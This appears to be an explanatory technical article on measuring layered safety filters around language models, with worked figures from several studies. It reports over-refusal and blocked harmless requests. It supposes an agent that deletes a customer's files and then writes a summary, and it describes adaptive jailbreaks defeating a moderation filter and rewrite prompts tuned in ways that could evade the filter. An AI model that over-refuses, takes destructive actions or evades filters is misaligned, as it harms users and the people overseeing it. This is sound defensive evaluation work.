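| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Users now see 15 harmful answers instead of 20. The input filter flagged 800 requests but stopped only 5 harmful answers from reaching users. The model would have responded harmlessly to 775 of the others, and the output filter would have caught the harmful answers to the remaining 20.

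Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a case much like this with Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model that refuses readily. A classifier that reads the model's activations blocked 514 of 800 harmful requests. Adding the classifier barely changed the outcomes, because few of the blocked requests would have received a harmful answer without it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual case for layers of protection as a calculation. If each layer misses a certain share of attacks, the share that gets past all of them is the product of those miss rates, provided that the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that check the same input, with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

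P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same items. In the table, the input filter misses 50% of the 50 requests and the output filter misses 40% of the answers. If the misses were independent, 20% (0.5 × 0.4), or 10 requests, would get past both filters. In fact 15 do, so ρ is about 0.41. Adding the output filter therefore reduces the misses from 25 to 15, rather than to the 10 that the product predicts.

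Errors can overlap because the filters learned from similar examples, or because the same network does both checks. Some requests are also harder than others for every safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared six safeguards, leaving out their strongest filter, and found that the safeguards' failures across harmful topics had an average correlation of 0.585. The correlation fell to 0.171 after they accounted for how easily the unprotected model gave harmful answers on each topic, so most of it came from differences between the topics.

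### Measuring detection at both ends

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters on the same requests. They merged five existing test sets and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful requests in ten categories. They matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions is paired with one about the history of bomb technology.

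The researchers turned the harmful requests into jailbreaks using several published techniques and sent them to seven models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers were harmful. Six filters then checked the requests, and five also checked the answers. The *input detection rate* is the share of requests that a filter flags, and the *output detection rate* is the share of answers it flags. The *pass rate* is the share of cases in which it flags neither the request nor the answer.

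The table gives the results for one jailbreak technique on Mistral-7B, which gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests without a filter. The column for independent errors shows the product of the two miss rates. The last column comes from a separate test on ordinary harmless requests.

| Filter | Requests flagged | Answers flagged | Pass rate if errors were independent | Measured pass rate | Harmless requests flagged |
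|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 71% | 34% | 19% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 27% | 33% | 49% | 55% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| GradSafe (requests only) | 89% | – | – | 11% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3, instructed to classify | 99% | 95% | under 1% | 1% | 14% |

In a test of the model alone, the technique would succeed 98% of the time. With Llama Guard checking both requests and answers, at most 8% of the requests could lead to a harmful answer that the user sees. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests may have overstated how often attacks succeed in practice because they left out the filters.

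The table also shows that the errors of the input and output checks overlap. OpenAI's service passed 29% of the requests, and in nearly all of those cases it also passed the answer, so the output check stopped almost nothing that the input check had missed.

This service's conditional recall can also be far below its ordinary recall. It flagged 77% of harmful requests in their plain form. Among the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer from Mistral-7B, it flagged 71% of those using the technique in the table but only 38% of those using another.

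The researchers also report that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. This is weak evidence that filters work, because Prompt Guard also flagged every harmless request. The main result also may not hold for attackers who adapt to the filter. In a preliminary test against OpenAI's service, adapting raised the attack success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter.

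Individual figures in the paper also need some caution. For one combination of model and technique, the paper reports that Prompt Guard flagged 99% of requests and had a pass rate of 29%, which is impossible by the paper's own definition. The contrast between model-only success and pass rates appears across many combinations, so it does not depend on a few such entries.

### Whether safer models leave harder cases

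Refusal training can change which harmful answers reach the filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of blatantly harmful answers and 40% of subtle ones. The table shows a hypothetical model's harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests before and after further training.

| | Blatant | Subtle | Caught | Missed | Conditional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 260 | 40 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| After | 20 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

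The training mostly removed answers that the filter would have caught anyway. Users see 20 harmful answers instead of 50, so the product is safer even though the filter's conditional recall has fallen. But the product improved less than the model's own score did. The model writes one-sixth as many harmful answers as before, and users see two-fifths as many.

Xin and colleagues similarly report that fewer jailbreaks succeeded against the two Llama models they tested, but that the requests and answers in the successful ones tended to be harder to detect. Their main results do not fully support the claim about detection, because the detection rates cover all answers, including refusals. A filter should not flag a refusal, so a low output detection rate may only mean that the model often refused.

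For two of the nine techniques tested on both models, the total shares of harmful and flagged answers are enough to show that Llama Guard's conditional recall was higher on Mistral-7B's answers than on Llama-2-7B's. With one of these techniques, Llama-2-7B answered 25% of the requests harmfully and Llama Guard flagged 6% of all its answers, so the filter caught at most 24% of the harmful ones, even if every flag was correct. Mistral-7B answered 94% harmfully and the filter flagged 76% of its answers, so it caught at least 74% of the harmful ones, even if it also flagged every harmless one. For the other seven techniques, the totals don't show which model's answers had the higher conditional recall.

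An older experiment suggests the opposite. *SQUARE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested one filter on two models, Naver's HyperCLOVA and OpenAI's GPT-3. The models were asked sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether to invest in Samsung, and people judged whether the answers were acceptable. For example, a confident prediction about the share price would be unacceptable. The filter reduced unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3.

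The filter reduced unacceptable answers by 24.3 percentage points for HyperCLOVA and 14.6 for GPT-3. As a share of each model's unacceptable answers, however, the reduction was larger for GPT-3, at 65% against 54%. GPT-3 was the safer model to begin with, so its safety did not leave the filter with harder cases, or at least not hard enough to make the filter less effective.

Each model wrote eight answers, and the filter picked the one it rated most acceptable rather than blocking unacceptable ones. On the researchers' test set, the filter recognized 79.7% of unacceptable answers. If it had blocked answers at that rate, 9.2% of HyperCLOVA's answers and 4.5% of GPT-3's would have been unacceptable and still got through. The measured figures are about twice as high, though choosing among eight answers is a different task from blocking one. Lee and colleagues had to run the filter with each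 model to find out how much it helped.

### Harmless requests lost to either component

A harmless request can fail because the model refuses it or because a filter blocks it. The share lost is:

P(lost) = P(model refuses) + P(filter blocks) − P(both)

Suppose a product receives 10,000 harmless requests. The model alone would refuse 2% of them, and the input filter blocks 3%. If the filter blocks all 200 requests that the model would have refused, the product rejects 300 requests, or 3%. If the two groups do not overlap, it rejects 500, or 5%. If the errors are independent, it rejects about 494. The separate scores therefore show only that the product's rate is between 3% and 5%, and only a test that records both results for each request can narrow that range.

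When the filter and the model make mistakes on the same requests, the product rejects fewer harmless requests but shows more harmful answers than it would if their mistakes fell on different requests. Adding a filter that makes different mistakes from the existing components will therefore usually catch more harm but also block more legitimate users.

The 3–5% range assumes that the filter only blocks requests and does not change how the model responds to the rest. Some safeguards do change those responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, including an extra system prompt that encourages refusals and a component that sends the model several slightly altered copies of each request. They tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmless requests, then all seven together.

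In the separate tests, 60 of the requests were refused or blocked because of at least one safeguard. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81. With all the safeguards combined, 83 were refused or blocked, including 23 that had got through every separate test. The system prompt and the altered copies together made the model refuse requests that it answered with only one of them. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the separate tests predicted that 90% would be refused or blocked, but the figure for the combination was 99.5%.

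The separate tests also underestimated how often harmful requests would succeed. The strongest filter stopped almost everything by itself, so the researchers removed it to test the other six safeguards together. The separate tests implied that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did. The best of the six let through 65% by itself.

The 47% prediction allowed for overlap between the safeguards' failures, because the researchers counted the topics on which every safeguard had failed. But they generated separate sets of requests for each safeguard and for the full combination. An attacker who adapts to the whole product may succeed more often than one would predict from the separate tests. The models were small and old, and the automated grader made errors, so the gap may be a different size in current products.

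### Comparing filters on the same answers

A developer who wants to compare several filters could run the whole product once with each. But a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one filter might receive more harmful answers than another by chance. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe a *replay* design that avoids this problem:

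1. The model writes one answer to each request.
2. Software passes that same answer to every filter.
3. For each filter, the software records whether the answer passed, how long the check took and how useful the result was.
4. The testers compare the decisions with labels for the answers.

Any difference between the results must then come from the filters. If the labels are reliable, the test gives each filter's conditional recall for that model. It also shows which harmful answers two filters both miss, so a developer can estimate their combined effect without assuming that their misses are independent. The replay covers only output filters that pass or block an answer. It cannot show what happens if a safeguard changes the request before the model sees it, or if a user rewords a question after a block.

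Kumar and colleagues used the method to study the trade-off between safety and usability. The table gives some of their F1 scores on SAGE, a set of harmful requests, and PHTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Higher is better on both.

| Filter | SAGE (harmful) | PHTest (harmless) | Average delay on the harmful sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.07 s |
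| Enkrypt AI | 0.904 | 0.920 | 0.05 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple instructions | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0.983 | 0.821 | 1.86 s |

Azure's filter blocked no harmless requests in PHTest but missed almost everything in SAGE. Asking Google's Gemini to reason step by step improved its detection but made it slower and more likely to block harmless requests. If each set contains only harmful or only harmless requests, the scores imply that Gemini's recall rose from about 86% to 97% and its false-positive rate from about 7% to 30%.

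Kumar and colleagues argue that results like these support their "no free lunch" hypothesis, that reducing the harm a filter misses always makes the system somewhat less useful or usable. The trade-off is clear when Gemini's instructions change, but it does not hold between every pair of filters. Enkrypt AI's filter scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten test sets and was also faster. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so independent testers should repeat that comparison.

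It is also unclear how closely the experiment followed the replay design. The published instructions for Gemini and the other general-purpose models are to evaluate "user queries", not answers. If those filters judged only the requests, their scores are ordinary benchmark results for input filters, and a developer would still need to replay the model's answers to measure the filters' conditional recall.

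## Scoring the whole pipeline by what the user receives

Separate scores for the filters and the model do not determine how the whole product will score, so testers can combine them and score the replies that users would get. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for several arrangements of the same filter. They work at Microsoft, which sells the filter, and at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

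### Usefulness and harmful exposure

In the study, every turn ends with either an answer or a hard block. The two main measures are:

Usefulness = shown answers that are harmless and relevant / all turns

Harmful exposure = shown answers that are harmful / all turns

The remaining turns end with a block or with a harmless but irrelevant answer.

Relevance has three grades. An answer gets a 3 if it deals thoroughly with the request, a 2 if it does so partly or vaguely, and a 1 if it is unrelated or is a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Grades 2 and 3 count as relevant. A refusal can therefore count as useful if it refers to what the user asked, and it gets a 3 if it also gives a reason and suggests something safer. A hard block never counts as useful, regardless of its message.

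Another measure, the *harmful-response rate*, is the share of displayed answers that are harmful, leaving out blocked turns. Hu and colleagues do not use it as their main safety measure because a developer can improve it by blocking more traffic. Suppose a product shows 1,000 answers, of which 30 are harmful, so the rate is 3%. The developer then blocks every request that mentions violence, sex or drugs, which leaves 400 answers, 4 of them harmful. The rate falls to 1%, but it doesn't account for the 600 requests that no longer get an answer.

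Harmful exposure also falls, from 3% to 0.4%, and it would be zero for a product that blocked everything, so testers need to report usefulness alongside either measure. Harmful exposure has the advantage of a fixed denominator. On a given set of turns, it changes only when the number of harmful answers changes, while the harmful-response rate also changes when the product shows more or fewer harmless answers.

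### The experiment

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 requests in English about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly severe. The researchers sent 289 to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1, with no earlier conversation, system prompt or external filters. People then labelled each request and answer on the severity scale of Microsoft's Azure filter, and the researchers counted those rated medium or high as harmful. By this standard, 618 of the requests were harmful, but only 46 of the answers were.

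The Azure filter checked the requests and the recorded answers, blocking anything it rated medium or above. The researchers could then work out what the user would have seen with the filter on the input, on the output or on both. As in the replay design, every configuration received the same answers. In the fourth configuration, the product rewrites a flagged answer instead of blocking it. The table gives the published percentages and the counts, which are calculated from the percentages where the paper does not print them.

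| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Harmful answers shown | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 46 | 0 |
| Input filter only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 16 | 622 |
| Output filter only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 30 | 120 |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 12 | 651 |
| Output filter with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 30 | 3 |

Filtering only the output made usefulness 38 percentage points higher than filtering only the input, but users saw nearly twice as many harmful answers. The harmful-response rate barely reflects this difference in safety. It was 2.55% with the input filter and 2.65% with the output filter, because the input filter also halved the number of answers shown.

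Hu and colleagues suggest that the output filter kept more useful answers because the models already handled most harmful requests safely. The models gave harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful requests. The input filter blocks harmful requests even when the models would have answered them safely.

### What the filter caught

We can calculate how well the filter worked in each position from the published counts. On the input, the filter flagged 622 requests, 41 of them harmless. It therefore caught 581 of the 618 harmful requests, a recall of 94%, with a false-positive rate of 6.5%.

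The output contained 46 harmful answers without a filter and 30 with one, so the filter caught 16. Its conditional recall was 35%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Of the 120 turns it blocked, 104 were useful answers, so only 13% of its flags were correct.

The product that filtered the input was much less useful, and although its filter caught 94% of harmful requests, it stopped only 30 of the 46 harmful answers (65%). A developer who saw only the component scores would probably choose that product.

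Nine of the harmful answers followed harmless requests, which an input filter has no reason to block. In one, the user wrote a single sentence identifying the thumbscrew as an instrument of torture from early modern Europe. GPT-4 agreed and described how it crushed the victim's fingers, and the annotators rated the description as medium-severity violence. An encyclopedia might print much the same text, so the 30 harmful answers that the output filter missed may not all be dangerous.

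The output filter might have done better if its developers had designed it for answers. Hu and colleagues point out that the filters they tested suit short texts that resemble requests. The median request in the benchmark is 17 words long and the median answer is 152. Hu and colleagues also used the same filter for requests and answers, so a product with a different filter for each might have a better combination of usefulness and exposure.

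They also repeated the comparison with other severity thresholds. The output filter alone gave the highest usefulness of the three filter placements each time. At the highest threshold, however, only seven answers counted as harmful, and the published rates imply that the filter blocked none of them while blocking 22 useful answers. The harmful-response rate rose from 0.56% to 0.57% because the same seven answers were part of a smaller total. The researchers changed the filter's threshold and the definition of harm together, so these results do not show whether a stricter filter would have caught the 30 answers missed at the medium threshold.

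Microsoft had an interest in a good result, but its filter missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers, even though people had labelled them on the filter's own scale. The texts in this benchmark are not public, which is a greater obstacle to checking the study than Microsoft's interest in the result.

### The most useful configuration under a ceiling

A filter that only blocks can never raise usefulness, so a developer who cared about nothing else would not install one. Hu and colleagues propose that the developer set a ceiling on harmful exposure, discard every configuration above it, and choose the most useful of the rest. Applied to the three filter placements, the rule gives these choices:

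| Highest exposure the developer accepts | Most useful placement |
|---|---|
| 2.40% or more | Output only |
| 1.28% to just under 2.40% | Input only |
| 0.96% to just under 1.28% | Both |
| Under 0.96% | None qualifies |

If rewriting is available, it replaces the output filter alone in the top row, because it has the same exposure and higher usefulness.

Meeting a stricter ceiling means blocking more useful answers for each harmful one stopped. The output filter blocks 104 useful answers to stop 16 harmful ones, or 6.5 for each. Adding the input filter stops 18 more harmful answers but blocks another 498 useful ones, or about 28 for each.

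The output filter's exposure of 2.40% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.69% to 3.41%, so a developer with a ceiling of 2.5% cannot be confident that this configuration meets it. The ceiling also has to assume the same share of harmful requests as the test. About half of the requests in this benchmark are harmful, so a product that receives one harmful request in a thousand would have a far lower exposure with the same filter and model.

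### Explained refusals and hard blocks

On this benchmark, the scoring substantially favours output filtering. When a user asks for something harmful, the turn usually counts as useful if the model declines with an explanation, but not if the input filter blocks the request, even though the user gets no harmful help in either case.

Without a filter, 1,175 turns counted as useful. At least 552 of them (47%) were harmless replies to harmful requests, since there were 581 such replies and at most 29 were irrelevant. Some of these replies corrected a prejudice or offered safer information, and others were refusals.

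There are reasons to give such replies some credit. Zheng and colleagues found that people react much less badly to general information than to a flat refusal, and someone who writes about harming themselves may need a thoughtful reply. But a developer can also write a helpful block message, perhaps with a crisis line number, and this measure would give it no credit.

To test the result, we can count only the 632 harmless requests, for which a block is clearly a failure. The input filter blocked 41 of them (6.5%), the output filter 26 (4.1%) and the two together 65 (10.3%). Output filtering still does better, but the gap is now 2.4 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. More than nine-tenths of the 38-point gap in usefulness therefore comes from harmful requests. This makes the case for filtering the output strong only for developers who consider a good refusal much better than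 a block message. With the input filter, users would see about half as many harmful answers.

### Rewriting flagged answers

The rewriting configuration adds several steps after the output filter flags an answer:

1. Small classifiers identify the subject of the request and decide whether to attempt a harmless version of the answer or write a refusal that fits the request.
2. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, writes the replacement, following instructions chosen for that case.
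3. The same output filter checks the replacement once.
4. If the replacement passes, the user sees it. If not, the user gets a hard block.

Of the 120 flagged answers, the classifiers sent 37 to be rewritten and 83 to be replaced by a refusal. The filter passed 117 of the replacements and blocked the other three. Human reviewers judged all 117 harmless and relevant. The replacements raised usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%. Of the original 120 answers, 16 were harmful and 104 were useful, so the product gave 13 more useful answers than it would have with no filter.

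Between 80 and 83 of those 117 replacements were refusals, so about 70% of the gain came from replacing a fixed message with a refusal written for the request. In one case, the user claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The original answer explained why this is false, citing access to education, discrimination and other factors. The filter flagged that answer, and the product replaced it with a short refusal that mentioned its policy and suggested exploring the evidence. Both replies count as useful, although the original did more to correct the user.

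Rewriting did not lower harmful exposure, because the filter never flagged the 30 harmful answers that users saw. It could have raised exposure if a harmful rewrite had passed the second check. None did, but with only 117 examples the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The researchers also read 109 replacements closely. The 37 substantive rewrites still addressed the harmless part of the request but were shorter, averaging 248 words instead of 382. The other 72 were refusals, which averaged 61 words, while the answers they replaced averaged 326. In some self-harm cases, the replacement left out a hotline or other crisis resources that the original answer had included. The records do not show how often this happened. A reply without the hotline can still count as harmless and relevant, so neither main measure reflects the omission.

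The method used to develop the rewriting instructions creates another risk. In the version that Hu and colleagues released, software tried different instructions and scored the results. Passing the filter made up 60% of the score, relevance 30% and an independent judgement of harmlessness 10%, with extra penalties for faults such as clearly harmful text. The software could therefore raise its score by finding wording that the filter does not recognize, as an attacker would try to do. The finished rewrites therefore need an independent check, which the people who labelled the 117 replacements provided for the main experiment.

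Rewriting also takes time. Choosing the instructions and writing the replacement took an average of 0.47 seconds when the small classifiers chose the instructions, and 13.8 seconds when a language model chose them. Versions that used GPT-5 to write the replacement took more than 17 seconds and were not clearly better. These times exclude generating the original answer and running both filter checks, so they do not measure a user's full wait.

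### ToxicChat and production traffic

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,654 requests from ToxicChat, the collection of messages from a public chatbot demo. GPT-5 wrote new answers, a filter from ToxicChat's creators checked them, and language models graded the results.

| Configuration | Usefulness | Harmful answers shown | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.79% | 75 | 0 |
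| Input filter only | 84.31% | 16 | 110 |
| Output filter only | 92.55% | 35 | 81 |
| Both | 83.20% | 11 | 170 |
| Output filter with rewriting | 95.99% | 35 | 15 |

The order is the same as before, but the gap between input and output filtering is 8 percentage points instead of 38. That fits the explanation above, since people had labelled only 13% of these requests as toxic. The filter was trained on about half of the requests, but leaving those out did not change the order. The grading is weaker, because the researchers had checked their automatic judge of harm against human labels for requests but not for answers.

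A side experiment shows that the usefulness measure counts many refusals as useful. The filter had flagged 230 of the ToxicChat answers, and the researchers tried four ways of replacing them. The version with the most useful replies (200 of 230) had instructions to rewrite every answer and never choose a refusal, yet an automatic judge classified 106 of its 230 outputs as refusals.

The researchers also replayed 150,454 inputs from a working product to compare using both filters with using only the output filter. The published rates imply that removing the input filter cut the number of blocked turns from 224 to 172. Of the 52 turns that got through, 38 began with a harmless request. The number of harmful answers shown to users rose from 118 to 120.

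On this evidence, the input filter did very little in normal use. But privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the messages, so the counts depend entirely on automatic labels that nobody checked. The replay also had no relevance labels, so it cannot show how the filter affected usefulness.

Input filtering can matter much more if the underlying model rarely refuses. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model without a filter answered 527 of 720 harmful requests, or 73.2%. When Jev, one of the models Mazzoni and Failla tested, screened the requests first, the model answered only 17, or 2.4%. Jev also blocked 24 safe requests from XSTest. The counts of answered requests may include harmless answers, so they are not directly comparable with harmful exposure. They still suggest that a developer who switches to a more compliant model should repeat the comparison before removing an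 input filter.

### Streaming and agents

Hu and colleagues assume that the output filter finishes its check before the user sees anything, which may not be true if the product streams its answers. Microsoft says that Azure's optional asynchronous mode sends text without delay and that the filter's warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. The median answer in the study's main benchmark is 988 characters long, so about half of the answers could appear in full before any warning arrived.

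A tester has to decide whether to count an answer as shown if the app displays it and later removes it. If it counts, exposure with the output filter could rise from 2.40% towards the 3.68% seen with no filter, while exposure with the input filter would stay at 1.28%. An output filter would then be of little use to a developer with a strict ceiling. Rewriting would also lose much of its value, because the user could already have read the original.

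An agent may do damage before there is any answer to check. It could delete a customer's files and then write a polite, accurate summary of what it had done. The summary would pass the output filter, and a tester who scored only that text might count the turn as useful. A filter on the request or on the agent's tool calls can act before the deletion. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which proposes an input filter to protect private data from attacks on agents, adds that blocking a request at the start saves the computing power the agent would have used to respond. It also suggests combining its filter with output checks.

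### Singapore's guidance on testing applications

The Singapore government's guidance centres on testing the finished application. It is based partly on a trial that matched 17 organizations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), much existing work tested the safety of models, but applications can fail in more places because they connect a model to other data and software. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also argues for testing applications, citing studies in which adding document retrieval or slightly changing the system prompt made a language model less safe.

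The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, distinguishes two kinds of test. *Output testing* treats the application as a closed box and checks its final replies. *Component testing* examines the parts, either by running one in isolation or by comparing the whole application with and without it. Hu and colleagues' comparison of a product with and without a filter is an example of component testing.

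Under the voluntary guidelines, testers start with output tests and use component tests mainly to find the cause of a failure. For a filter, they collect the harmful replies it missed and the harmless messages it blocked, then look up the harm score for each. If a harmful reply scored just below the threshold, lowering the threshold might fix the problem. If the filter did not recognize the harm at all, the product may need another filter. Applying this procedure to the 30 harmful answers in the Microsoft and Goodfire study would show how many a stricter threshold could catch.

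This approach tests the filter on texts from the actual product, which avoids some of the problems with benchmark recall. But testers can't calculate how often the filter fails from a collection of failures alone. They also need the cases it handled correctly.

IMDA recommends testing components even when the output looks good, because a correct result can hide a fault inside the application. Its example is a system that gives the right answer despite retrieving irrelevant documents. Similarly, a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can hide a weak filter.

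IMDA also wants testers to measure helpfulness, but what counts as helpful depends on the application. A travel chatbot may reasonably decline to give emotional support, while the same refusal from a mental health chatbot could be harmful. Testers who use Hu and colleagues' relevance grades would therefore have to adapt them to each product.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its filters, tools and memory. The Microsoft and Goodfire experiment does not meet this standard, because it used single messages, no system prompt and stored answers. Its results are better evidence about where to put a filter than about how safe any particular product is.

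The institute also recommends treating some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score. Choosing the most useful configuration under a ceiling on harmful exposure doesn't do this, because the description of the thumbscrew and a set of bomb-making instructions each count as one harmful answer. A developer could keep the ceiling and also require that no test produce instructions for a weapon.

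Singapore AISI advises evaluators of agents to score the steps as well as the result, including whether the agent used its tools correctly and described its actions accurately. Comparing the agent's summary with the customer's files would catch the deletion that an output filter missed. Evaluators can then use component tests and activity logs to decide whether to change the checks on tool use, the output filter or the system prompt.

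## Capability scores when a filter refuses or hands over to another model

A capability benchmark measures the share of tasks a model gets right, using tasks that have known answers or automatic checks. If a filter blocks one of those tasks or passes it to another model, the tester has to decide whether to count the result and which model to credit.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model with the same weights. It offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software, and Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Because the weights are the same, any difference in score that is too large to be chance should come from the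 classifiers and the fallback.

### What a user gets after a flag

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a test report on the two models, what happened to a flagged request depended on how it arrived. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically and the app told the user. The API blocked the request by default and returned a label giving the category. Developers could send the request elsewhere themselves or choose to have Anthropic's servers pass it to Opus. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers pay separately for each model's output and may need to know which model their software is using.

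If two people sent "Fable 5" the same biology question, one could therefore get an answer from Opus and the other no answer. Most outside evaluators used the API, so they had to choose which of these products to test.

Even a test with fallback may not match a long conversation in the app. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the app stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. An app user may therefore get Opus for every question after the first flag, while a benchmark of separate questions starts each one with Fable. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so something the user never typed can cause the switch.

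### The scores published for both configurations

Anthropic chose which configuration to test "depending on context". It tested Mythos 5 to show the model's underlying ability and Fable 5 to show what the public would get. Only four tests in its summary of capabilities have scores for both configurations.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
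| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |

The classifiers made almost no difference on three of these tests. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the two configurations did equally well on all the other trials, the gap between them is:

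Mythos score − Fable score = share of trials handed over × difference in score on those trials

If the handed-over trials account for the whole 3.7-point gap, the difference on those trials would be about 18 points (3.7/0.209). Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the whole test. Opus may be weaker on the kinds of task that the classifiers flag, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower scores. Some of the 3.7 points could also be chance, because each model had only about 445 trials.

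For several tests that the classifiers affect most, Anthropic published only a score with the filters off. It reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, but gives no figure for Fable 5. It also left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version, because the cybersecurity classifiers block such tasks. On ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, those classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a release-day commentary, cautions that the public might not get the advertised performance.

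Anthropic's safety tests show the same dependence on subject. Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09% of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. The new classifiers probably don't cover most of these areas. Adding the Claude app's system prompt had a larger effect, raising Fable 5's figure to 98.51%. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the prompt raised the share that Fable 5 handled appropriately from 58% to 96%.

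The classifiers mattered much more when another model spent up to 50 steps trying to get help with misuse. Over half of those conversations with Fable 5 fell back to Opus. Fable 5 appeared less open to misuse than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also tested behind its production classifiers.

### Three scoring rules

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks. A filter diverts D of them, and the first model completes the rest by itself, getting C right. If there is a fallback, it gets B of the diverted tasks right. A tester can then report any of these scores:

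Refusals as failures = C / N

Blended score = (C + B) / N

Own-answers score = C / (N − D)

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, has published enough detail to calculate all three for Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two of the scores and the number of tasks in which a fallback model helped. The fallbacks were Opus 4.8 and the newer Opus 5. In the table, the counts of solved tasks and the own-answers scores are calculated from those figures. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

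| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
| Diverted | 195 | 23 |
| Solved by Fable 5.1 alone | 28 | 211 |
| Solved with a fallback's help | 32 | 16 |
| Refusals as failures | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Blended score | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Own-answers score | 41.8% | 86.5% |

One run on SRE Bench can therefore yield a score of 11%, 23% or 42%. The lowest score is close to what a developer gets from the API without a fallback, and the blended score is closer to what an app user gets. The own-answers score measures how well Fable 5.1 did on the tasks it was allowed to finish.

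It is not always clear which model solved an agentic task, because Fable may do most of the work before a classifier stops it and Opus takes over. The blended score credits the product for the result, while counting the task as a failure ignores what Fable had already done.

### GPQA Diamond and the overall rankings

Vals AI tested Fable 5 in June with Opus 4.8 as the fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a blended score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

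If both scores come from the same answers, Opus must have correctly answered 37.6% of the questions (93.18 − 55.56), so the classifiers diverted at least that share. They diverted at most 44.4%, because Fable answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself was therefore between 89% and 100%.

The blended score is within the margin of error of Mythos 5's 94.1%, even though Opus 4.8 answered about two-fifths of the questions, so Opus 4.8 is evidently good at them too. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond *saturated*, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. A blended score on such a test can hide a large handover. Counting refusals as failures reveals the handover, but a reader who sees only the 55.56% might conclude that Fable 5 is bad at science. Reporting the fallback rate next to the score would prevent both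 problems.

Vals AI's overall index, which measures economically useful work, hardly changed. It fell from 75.14% to 74.92% according to the Batch article, though Vals AI's own page gives the first figure as 75.15%. Few of the index's tasks can have depended on the fallback. The index is therefore a reasonable guide for an accountant, but it would badly mislead a biology laboratory, because Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions.

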